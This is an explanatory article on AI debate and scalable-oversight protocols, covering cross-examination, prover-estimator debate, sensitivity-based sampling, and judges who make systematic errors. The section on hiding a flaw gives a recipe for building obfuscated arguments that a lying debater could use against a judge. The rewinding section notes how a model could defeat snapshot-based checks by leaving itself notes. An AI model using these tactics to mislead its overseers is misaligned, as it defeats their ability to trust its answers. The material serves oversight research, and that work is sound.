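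The researcher doesn't have to supply the plan either, because Alice can propose one with a step-by-step justification. *M* then becomes an instruction to check each step of the justification and then carry out the plan. Bob can challenge any step of the justification or the plan.

### Cross-examination

A liar can use the ambiguity of natural language to evade step 3. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that people held at OpenAI in late 2019 about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. When the honest debater attacked a claim, the dishonest one would often say they had meant something else, choosing whatever meaning suited that part of the argument.

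Their remedy was to let a debater question several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. Each copy knows only what the opponent knew when it wrote the disputed text. If the dishonest debater hasn't settled what the claim means, its copies will give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge. If it has settled the meaning, the honest debater can attack the flaw directly. This is easy to arrange with language models, by rerunning the model with the later messages removed, but people have to improvise, for example by debating in teams of two.

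In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody could write such evidence down, but if a debater's copies must agree about every part of it, the debater has in effect committed to one version, and the judge only has to look at a small piece.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination in the transcript protocol too. Without it, they use halving, as in the prime example. Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. The judge then has to read a series of snapshots, each as large as the computation's memory, whereas in the transcript protocol the judge reads only one step and the lines it depends on.

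### Raters who disagree

So far, *O* has given one fixed answer to each question. Real raters disagree about whether a study is flawed, and the same rater may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat *O* as stochastic, meaning it answers yes with some probability.

Alice now states a probability at each step, and a random draw with that probability decides the next line of the transcript. To stop either side from rigging the draw, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the line is "yes" if that part is no greater than Alice's probability. The fractional part is random as long as at least one debater picks at random.

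Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

If Alice's probabilities only have to be "close enough", she can shade each one by an amount too small for the raters to reveal. Suppose the instructions contain 1,000 questions, and the conclusion is "yes" only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.8%, the conclusion is "yes" about 14% of the time. If Alice claims 99.98% for each answer, her figures imply a "yes" about 82% of the time. Bob can challenge any single step, but a hundred raters would most likely all answer yes under either figure.

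To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if *O*′ is another oracle whose probabilities all lie within some distance δ of *O*'s, then replacing *O* with *O*′ changes the probability of a "yes" from *M* by less than *K* times δ:

|P(*M*^*O*(*x*) = 1) − P(*M*^*O*′(*x*) = 1)| < *K* · max |P(*O*(*z*) = 1) − P(*O*′(*z*) = 1)|

Here the maximum is over all questions *z* that one could ask *O*. In the example with 1,000 questions, *K* has to be in the hundreds. If the instructions were instead to pick one of the 1,000 questions at random and report its answer, changing every probability by 0.0018 would change the result by at most 0.0018, and *K* could be close to 1.

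The number of human answers grows with *K*². Every procedure of *T* steps satisfies the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, so the protocol saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the designers can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

A "constant" number of human answers can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a challenge when *K* = 1 requires about 20 million human answers. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number substantially. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a proof-checking program. The result describes how the number of human answers scales and isn't an estimate of how many would be needed in practice.

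### The whole argument has to exist

These protocols require little human time because the debaters do the lengthy work. Alice has to write out an argument so complete that a sufficiently patient person could check every step.

Some computations may not break down into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers the strongest version of this worry with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so a version of the system's computation in steps that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer.

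That doesn't help much in practice. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million-step computation becomes a trillion-step argument. A model might have absorbed a useful rule of thumb from its entire training data, and justifying the rule to a person might require going through all that data again. The natural remedy is to split the argument into sub-claims and expand only the disputed ones, but then a liar can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find.

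### Why one prover isn't enough

Long before AI debate, Shamir showed in 1992 that a judge could verify the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning one untrusted prover. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, seems to make the second debater unnecessary.

Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes the product *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A long logical formula becomes a polynomial, which also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a judge who tests a random point will almost certainly catch a prover who lies about a polynomial.

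The judge therefore has to know what the formula gives when *a* is, say, 17. The judge can work this out if every step is ordinary logic, but not if one step is to ask a person whether a study is flawed, because nobody can say how that person would answer a question in which 17 has replaced "yes". A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because it is false for some oracles.

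The debate theorem relativizes. The formula with alternating ∃ and ∀ describes the debate directly, and the debaters don't need to know how *H* works internally, so *H* can consult a person as it runs.

Suppose *M* asks *O* 1,000 unrelated questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A lone prover can reverse the result by misreporting one answer, and a judge who checks 100 answers at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. In a debate, the second debater, Bob, points the judge to the false answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives much the same intuition for Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's proof that no one-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle.

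### How much of the debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest side plays well. The debate itself can be any length.

Suppose a circuit of *s* two-input logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then writes the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

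The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If a judge would normally read a whole debate and then apply a fast procedure to it, Alice can write out every step of that procedure and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge then checks only the step Bob picked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here O(log *n*) means at most a constant multiple of log *n* for a question of *n* bits, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a polynomial-length advice string that is the same for all questions of a given length.

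No protocol can do much better. The value of each bit the judge reads can determine which of two bits they read next, so a judge who reads ten bits has at most 1,023 different bits they could read across all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge therefore needs to read at least log₂ *n* bits. Choosing which bits to read at random lowers this minimum by at most about three.

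Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for a question of a million bits, the judge must read at least around 20 bits, however complex the problem. If the judge's procedure needs *n*² gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, the upper bound is 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the million.

The result is weaker for human judges than it seems. Most of the bits are an address, like a page and line number, so the 2023 protocol already needed little actual judging. The result also assumes, again, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that everyone knows the judge's circuit, but nobody has such a circuit for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values among their open problems, because they don't yet know how including such questions would change the count.

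### One prover after all, under conditions

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Equal ability matters less than they suggest, because the honest side in doubly-efficient debate can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power as long as it can carry out *M* itself. The rest of the objection stands, since the theorems show that an honest debater would win but not that training will produce one.

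Their alternative uses one prover and assumes the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to a full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later changes. It then proves that the instructions lead from those answers to the claimed result, and the judge checks 2/ε of the answers at random.

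With ε = 5%, that means 40 human judgments. If more than 5% of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 40 checks pass is at most 13%, and repeating the procedure lowers it further. If 5% or fewer are false, the result is still right.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since human answers are unreliable and a conclusion that depends on a few of them doesn't mean much. However, their opening example, the legal contract, isn't a robust task, because one bad passage changes the answer. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people. But with 1,000 passages and five raters for each, three false answers out of 5,000 could still hide a bad passage. This case is easy for debate, because an opponent can point to the passage.

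Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. One can convert a database into that form, but a human judge would again have to answer questions about the number 17.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, keep the robustness assumption but replace the cryptography with rewinding, which only works on software. The judge saves a snapshot of the AI model, asks it one question, restores the snapshot and asks another. The model doesn't remember earlier questions, so it can't make its answers consistent with each other, much as in cross-examination. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes outside the snapshot. One reason they give for avoiding cryptography is that it rests on unproven assumptions, which are coming under increasing scrutiny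 as AI advances.

They tested the method on the digit task from 2018. The oracle was a classifier like the judge in that experiment. The computation showed it many sets of six bright pixels from one image and took a majority vote. With 2^26 sets, about 67 million, the judge needed only about 76 queries to verify the result. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation.

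Guan and colleagues used only images on which a first vote of 256 sets of pixels picked the correct digit by a clear margin. That is reasonable for measuring how much work the method takes, but it leaves out images where most sets of pixels suggest the wrong digit. On those images, an honest prover would prove the wrong digit.

### What the theorems count as correct

These theorems guarantee agreement with *M*^*O*(*x*), or with *H* where the judge is an algorithm, whether there is one prover or two. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that formal work of this kind treats the human's answers as correct by definition. The model therefore accounts for the effort of consulting the human but rules out human error.

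*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise describes the goal as giving AI systems the incentives they would have if human judgment were unlimited. In the caffeine example, suppose three quarters of raters see a clear flaw in a study that is actually sound. A debater who knows the study is sound still has to write "three quarters", because an opponent can have the raters polled, and a larger poll would only confirm the figure.

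The instructions can also be wrong. A rule that admits only trials of six weeks or longer might exclude the studies that got the answer right, and every debater would have to follow it. The proofs leave the choice of both *M* and *O* to the designers. Anyone who treats *M*^*O*(*x*) as the fact has to assume separately that the instructions, combined with this person's answers, lead to the truth.

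## Arguments with hidden flaws, and protocols that deal with them

In the debate about the primes up to 100, Bob could count primes himself, so he could always challenge a range in which Alice's count was wrong. If he couldn't count them, he would have to guess which half contained the error each time Alice split a range. With a range up to 2^400, his chance of finding the error would be one in 2^400, so Alice could lie with almost no risk of being caught.

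Human debaters ran into this problem in the next stage of the OpenAI experiments, where they debated physics puzzles, as Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). The researchers wanted judges who were attentive but needed the debate, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions in a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debaters broke their answers into claims, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

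Whenever dishonest debaters found a new trick, Barnes and Christiano added a rule against it. For example, some debaters kept asking the same question to stop the debate from reaching anything the judge could decide, so debaters had to give up part of their score to choose the next claim. Debaters could also gain by being overconfident. If one debater gives a claim a 99.99% probability when the right figure is 98%, the claim will still turn out true 98% of the time, and each time it does, the overconfident debater will look better than one who said 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities so that accurate estimates do best on average.

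They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a few flawed steps make the conclusion wrong, and both debaters know it's wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The argument is also too long for them to find a flaw by checking steps at random. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A number nobody can factor

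The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that it is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, without finding any of them.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does and proves that the test works. The liar picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting the ranges, almost every claim that reaches the judge will be true.

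The liar can also claim that the honest debater's proof has a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides, and any step the judge checks will probably look fine.

This example works only while factoring is hard. In September, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with the AI model Claude. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1 and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder than the record. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which systems were affected. Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, but someone may be able to. A fast way to factor would ruin this example but would not solve the general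 problem, which arises whenever it is easier to know that an argument has a flaw than to find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to cause trouble in real debates. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so if the dishonest debater can't point to a mistake, there probably isn't one.

### How to hide a flaw

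Other obfuscated arguments are less conspicuous. Barnes and Christiano showed how to build one to support a false claim *F*. The liar picks a statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if *A* is false, and the second if *A* is true, because *F* is false.

The liar then defends each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements *B* and *C*. That makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still only one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In a debate held in ordinary language, the liar would choose statements that sound like something an honest debater would say.

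Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how well the tactic works outside their own group of debaters.

The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on each step being right, because honest arguments can also have this structure. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the claims at the bottom of each argument differed by at most about four percentage points, for instance 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

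They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument has to be either short or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were. This was much less than they had hoped for earlier. With cross-examination and debaters who have unlimited computing power, debate could in theory handle every problem in NEXP. They now expected debate between polynomial-time debaters to handle only MA, the class of problems with proofs short enough to write out in full and easy enough for a fast randomised algorithm to check.

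### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets her split claims again. Bob only has to estimate how likely Alice's claims are to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates.

The debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
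2. Alice bets that Bob's latest estimate is too low or too high, or says that it's about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities determines which sub-claims count as true in this round, and so whether the claim they support does.
4. If Alice bet "too low", she receives the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier estimate of the claim. If she bet "too high", she receives the estimate minus the result. Either amount can be negative, and if she said "about right" she receives nothing.
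5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim and Bob's estimate of it. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, every round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and that judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's total. The stakes grow by ρ because ρ also measures the argument's stability, meaning how far small errors in Bob's estimates can change the conclusion. Suppose his probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however he arranges these errors,

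P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

For example, suppose everyone agrees to accept that a drug works if more than half of 90 studies are sound and found an effect, and 60 of them meet that standard. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of those 60 fail. Bob can guarantee this by claiming that a random 15 of the 60 are flawed. He then gives each study a one in four chance of being flawed, so his estimate for each is off by only a quarter. No other arrangement makes the conclusion wrong every time with smaller errors, so ρ is 4.

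### What happens when someone lies

Suppose Alice truthfully says that the drug works, and Bob lies by putting the probability at 10%. With one round of splitting, the stakes are 1/16 for Alice's opening answer, 1/4 for the round with the studies, and 1 for the human check. Alice bets that 10% is too low.

If Bob then gives honest estimates for the studies, the majority holds up, and Alice wins 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225. To stay consistent with his 10%, he has to make the majority fail 90% of the time, so his estimates for the good studies must average 77.5% or less. Alice picks one of these studies and bets that his estimate is too low. The person finds that the study is sound, and Alice wins 1 × 0.225.

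The two amounts are the same because Bob can make his error four times smaller by spreading it across the studies, but the stakes also grow by a factor of four. Including her small expected reward for the opening answer, Alice gets about 0.23. If Bob had been honest from the start, she would have got only 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob therefore does better by telling the truth, even though it means agreeing with his opponent.

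Now suppose Alice lies by claiming that a number is prime when both debaters know it's the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob doesn't know which claim is false, so he says that exactly one is and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a range and bet against him. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Betting that it's too high also averages to zero. She can profit on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

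Most obfuscated arguments aren't this symmetrical, so Bob needs a more complicated pattern of estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs not much more computation than she does and whose estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth. They construct him by starting with uniform guesses and repeatedly correcting whatever error Alice could still exploit. Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way.

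### The guarantees

In the formulas below, *x* is a question, *A*(*x*) is Alice's answer, and *L*(*x*) is the correct answer, assuming the person's final judgments are right. *V* is Alice's total reward, *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split, and *d* is the number of times the disputed claim is split.

**Completeness.** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every question that comes up in her argument, and the argument is ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that guarantees, against any Bob,

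E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

where E means the average. If these conditions each fail on a fraction γ of the questions, the guarantee still holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

**Soundness.** For every strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

E[*V*] ≤ P(*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*))/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable. An Alice who is right on 70% of questions therefore gets at most about 70% of what an honest Alice could guarantee herself.

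These two results lead to a statement about equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other responds as well as possible. Here Alice leads, because a Bob who wins at reasonable cost may have to be designed for her particular strategy. Suppose stability and Alice's ability to answer each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, and both players are within that same amount of their best possible rewards. Then

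P(*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)) > 1 − 5ε

This condition is hard to meet. With ρ = 4, three levels of splitting and ε = 1%, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions, but only if training brings both players within 1/25,600 of their best rewards, in a game where the last bet alone can be worth 1. Bob may also have to do an enormous amount of work. The published bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about 260,000 for six sub-claims and more than 10^81 for 90, so the theorem is useful only when each split produces a few sub-claims. A literature review of 90 studies helps explain stability, but it has too many sub-claims for the bound to be useful.

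For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response. They also note that designers could check whether training worked by looking at Alice's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments that she can defend.

### A mistake in the first version

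The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because the definition of stability limited the errors in Bob's *conditional* probabilities (his estimates for each sub-claim given the answers to others). The corrected version of July 2026 instead limits the errors in his *marginal* probabilities (his overall estimates for each sub-claim).

A correct theorem has to cover lies like Bob's about the drug, so it has to limit marginal errors rather than conditional ones. Bob says that exactly 15 of the 60 good studies are flawed. If someone checks them in order and 14 have failed with one left, Bob has to say that the last one is certainly flawed. That conditional estimate is completely wrong, so a small limit on conditional errors would exclude the lie. But his overall, or marginal, estimate for each study is off by only a quarter, and that is the estimate Alice can bet against in the next round.

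Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version lists them as authors.

### Whether this solves the problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) emphasise in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other researchers, that arguments must be stable for debate to be useful, but not for it to be safe. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she loses, but an unstable argument doesn't help her win with a wrong answer. They leave open whether most questions have stable arguments.

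The mathematics impressed Barnes, but she said it shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split arguments up, and she found the paper's title "a bit misleading". She and Christiano had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. She had always known that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also means giving up on those honest arguments. The new protocol gives up on them too, and she didn't think it solved the examples from 2020.

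Jacob Pfau, another researcher, replied that many people who knew about the problem should still change their minds. They might have believed that obfuscation would lead a judge to accept false claims, when it only has to prevent the judge from accepting some true ones. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and said he hoped for more experiments with people.

Barnes has the better case on the question she asked. Pfau's point still matters for training, because rewarding a system for false answers is much worse than being unable to reward it for some true ones. How much debate loses depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which the theorem does not establish.

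Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might rarely come up. Her recipe for constructing them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a future protocol might recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to quickly find any flaw. Mathematicians can often tell straight away whether a proposed lemma is correct, so a flaw would be easier to find in a proof that a primality test works than in a claim that thousands of ranges contain no factor.

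The guarantee also depends on the debaters being well matched. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes they have access to the same heuristics, for instance because they are copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger model, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Objecting or sampling

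Li, Xun and Chen later designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, which they published in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works for the same kind of stable arguments, but Bob no longer estimates anything.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers have to imply the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above a limit set in advance. If he's right, Alice loses immediately.
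3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that.
4. At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Mathematicians call it *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one.

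In the drug example, each of the 60 studies that Alice counts in her favour gets a weight of 1/15, because it takes 15 errors to overturn the majority, and the weights add up to 4. If the drug doesn't work by the agreed standard, at least 15 of the 60 studies must be bad, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one at random, even if he knows nothing about the studies.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim if she is lying |
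|---|---|---|
| Three arguments, all said to hold, any one of which would be enough | 1 | 100% |
| Two thirds of the studies support the claim | 4 | at least 25% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | at least 2% |
| All *n* steps are correct (an AND of *n* claims) | *n* | at least 1/*n* |

If the majority is 50 studies out of 99, one bad study among them is enough to overturn it, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

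The chances multiply across levels, so with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, each run has at least a 1/(4 × 4 × 4) = 1/64 chance of ending at a false sub-claim. Exposing a lie therefore takes at most 64 runs on average, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, the full argument would have 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions, but only about 190 would need to be checked for that 95% chance.

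A lying Alice might still have a 63 in 64 chance of winning a single run, though, while an honest Alice always wins. Training on single debates would have to detect that difference of less than two percentage points, so the protocol needs either many runs per question or very many questions.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In the newer protocol, unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob can follow the same instructions against any Alice. He calculates ρ, objects if it's too high, and otherwise samples. If Alice's answer is wrong, enough runs will almost certainly expose it. If her answer is right and she can defend a sufficiently stable argument for it, she wins every run by answering honestly, whatever Bob does.

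A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Because Bob has a dominant strategy, he doesn't have to keep adapting to changes in Alice's strategy during training. The guarantee also covers each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Alice's average reward limits how often she can be wrong, but a particular wrong answer might still earn her a good reward.

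Bob's job is also much easier than in the original theory, where Irving and colleagues relied on him to know which of Alice's sub-claims was false. Here he only has to understand the argument's structure, so obfuscation gives Alice no advantage.

### Why no protocol can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a matching lower bound. Suppose that even the best argument for a claim has a ρ of at least 4 at each of three levels, and that its leaf questions are all different. Then any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers from the judge. The protocol needs about 190, only about three times as many. In general, the number of answers has to grow in proportion to ρ^*d*, as the protocol's does.

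The proof holds even when Bob is honest and helps the judge, and both can see the whole argument. Suppose they can ask about one of the 60 good drug studies. However they choose it, some set of 15 studies has at most a one in four chance of including it. If these 15 were flawed, the conclusion would be wrong, but at least three quarters of the time Bob and the judge would see exactly what they'd see if all 60 were sound. The same reasoning applies at each level, so the chances multiply.

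The bound assumes that the judge is a black box, so Bob can learn how the judge would answer a leaf question only by asking it. All previous theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption, and the paper concludes that theorists will have to relax it to handle less stable arguments. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE shows how much they might gain, but it requires the equivalent of reading the judge's source code, which the paper considers implausible for human judges. A weaker assumption about how human judgments relate to each other might still help.

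The paper also raises the possibility of using Bob's own knowledge. The protocol assumes Bob doesn't know which sub-claims are false, though a copy of Alice often would. This idea is close to Barnes's second hope, but nobody can yet tell the judge when Bob's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one.

### True claims that lose

Both protocols reject some true claims because the only arguments Alice can find for them are too delicate. For example, if a narrow majority of studies support a claim, such as 50 of 99, Alice loses even if she has read all 99 and made no mistakes.

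Long chains of reasoning are a more important case. A debater can always split a computation into its first and second halves and claim that both are correct, which gives a ρ of 2. But a computation of *T* steps requires log₂ *T* such splits, and multiplying 2 by itself that many times gives *T*. Catching a lie by sampling therefore takes about as many checks as checking every step. Many of the honest physics arguments in the 2020 experiments had the same weakness, since one error could undermine the whole argument.

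The designers can allow more delicate arguments by raising the limit on ρ and doing more runs. This is practical for a short argument. If a claim depends on 20 sub-claims that a person can judge directly, 59 runs give a 95% chance of catching a lie. If each of those sub-claims depends on 20 more, and each of those on another 20, the same chance takes about 24,000 runs. Checking all 8,000 of the lowest-level claims directly would be less work.

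Both papers defend the restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being right. This is convincing for a literature review, where Alice can look for more evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent pieces of evidence behind them. The judge would then need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent. For software, Alice could supply many overlapping tests, so that even if Bob doubts any one of them, the others still indicate that the code probably works.

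It's less convincing for claims that nothing is wrong, such as the claim that a contract drafted by an AI model is sound. If the contract has 1,000 passages, ρ is 1,000. Alice may be certain that the contract is sound and still have no stable argument for that claim, unless she can find independent evidence for each passage and the judge can combine the evidence reliably.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would solve the problem for long proofs, in which every step has to be right but none needs a human opinion. The contract would still be a problem, because only a person can say whether a passage does what the client wants.

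## What the proofs give when the judge is systematically wrong

The guarantees so far assume that a person's answers to leaf questions (the small sub-claims at the bottom of an argument) are correct, or at least treat them as the standard to meet. But people make mistakes, and whether those mistakes ruin a debate depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they recur in the same places.

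### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it doesn't

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 of them do. A judge decides whether each study supports the claim. The judge can be wrong about 16 of the 66 and still reach the right verdict, because 50 remain. A 17th error leaves 49, so the judge wrongly finds the claim false.

If the judge is wrong about 5% of studies, at random, it gets about three of the 66 wrong on average, and the chance that it gets 17 or more wrong is about one in 55 million. Repetition reduces random error. If three such judges vote on each study, the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%.

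Now suppose the judge makes no random mistakes but believes that a study with fewer than 100 participants proves nothing. If 17 of the 66 studies are sound but smaller than that, the judge will wrongly dismiss all 17. This error is systematic, meaning that the judge makes it predictably. Asking the judge again, or asking a colleague who learned the same rule, produces the same answer.

If only ten of the 66 studies were small, Alice, who is defending the claim, could still win by conceding those ten and relying on the other 56. She would then be saying something false about ten studies to reach a true conclusion. With 17 small studies, she has only 49 left, which is too few. A patient judge who went through all 99 would also reject the claim, so a better debate can't help her unless it changes the judge's belief about small studies. Irving notes that systematic biases can spoil the full procedure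 before training makes any difference.

Human judges could have many such biases. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mention anchoring, which skews people's numerical estimates, and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes which of two options people prefer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

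### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

With Benjamin Hilton, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a protocol that could tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. If *O* is the judge and μ is a probability distribution over questions *z*, the assumption is

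P(*O* answers *z* wrongly) ≤ ε, for *z* drawn from μ

Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, but Bob has an extra power.

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them, measured by μ.
2. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that would win only because of the judge's mistakes. Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong, since they fit within his allowance, and put in the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a judge who makes no mistakes, and Alice loses.

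Bob can also misuse this power to change correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives every set of errors of this size.

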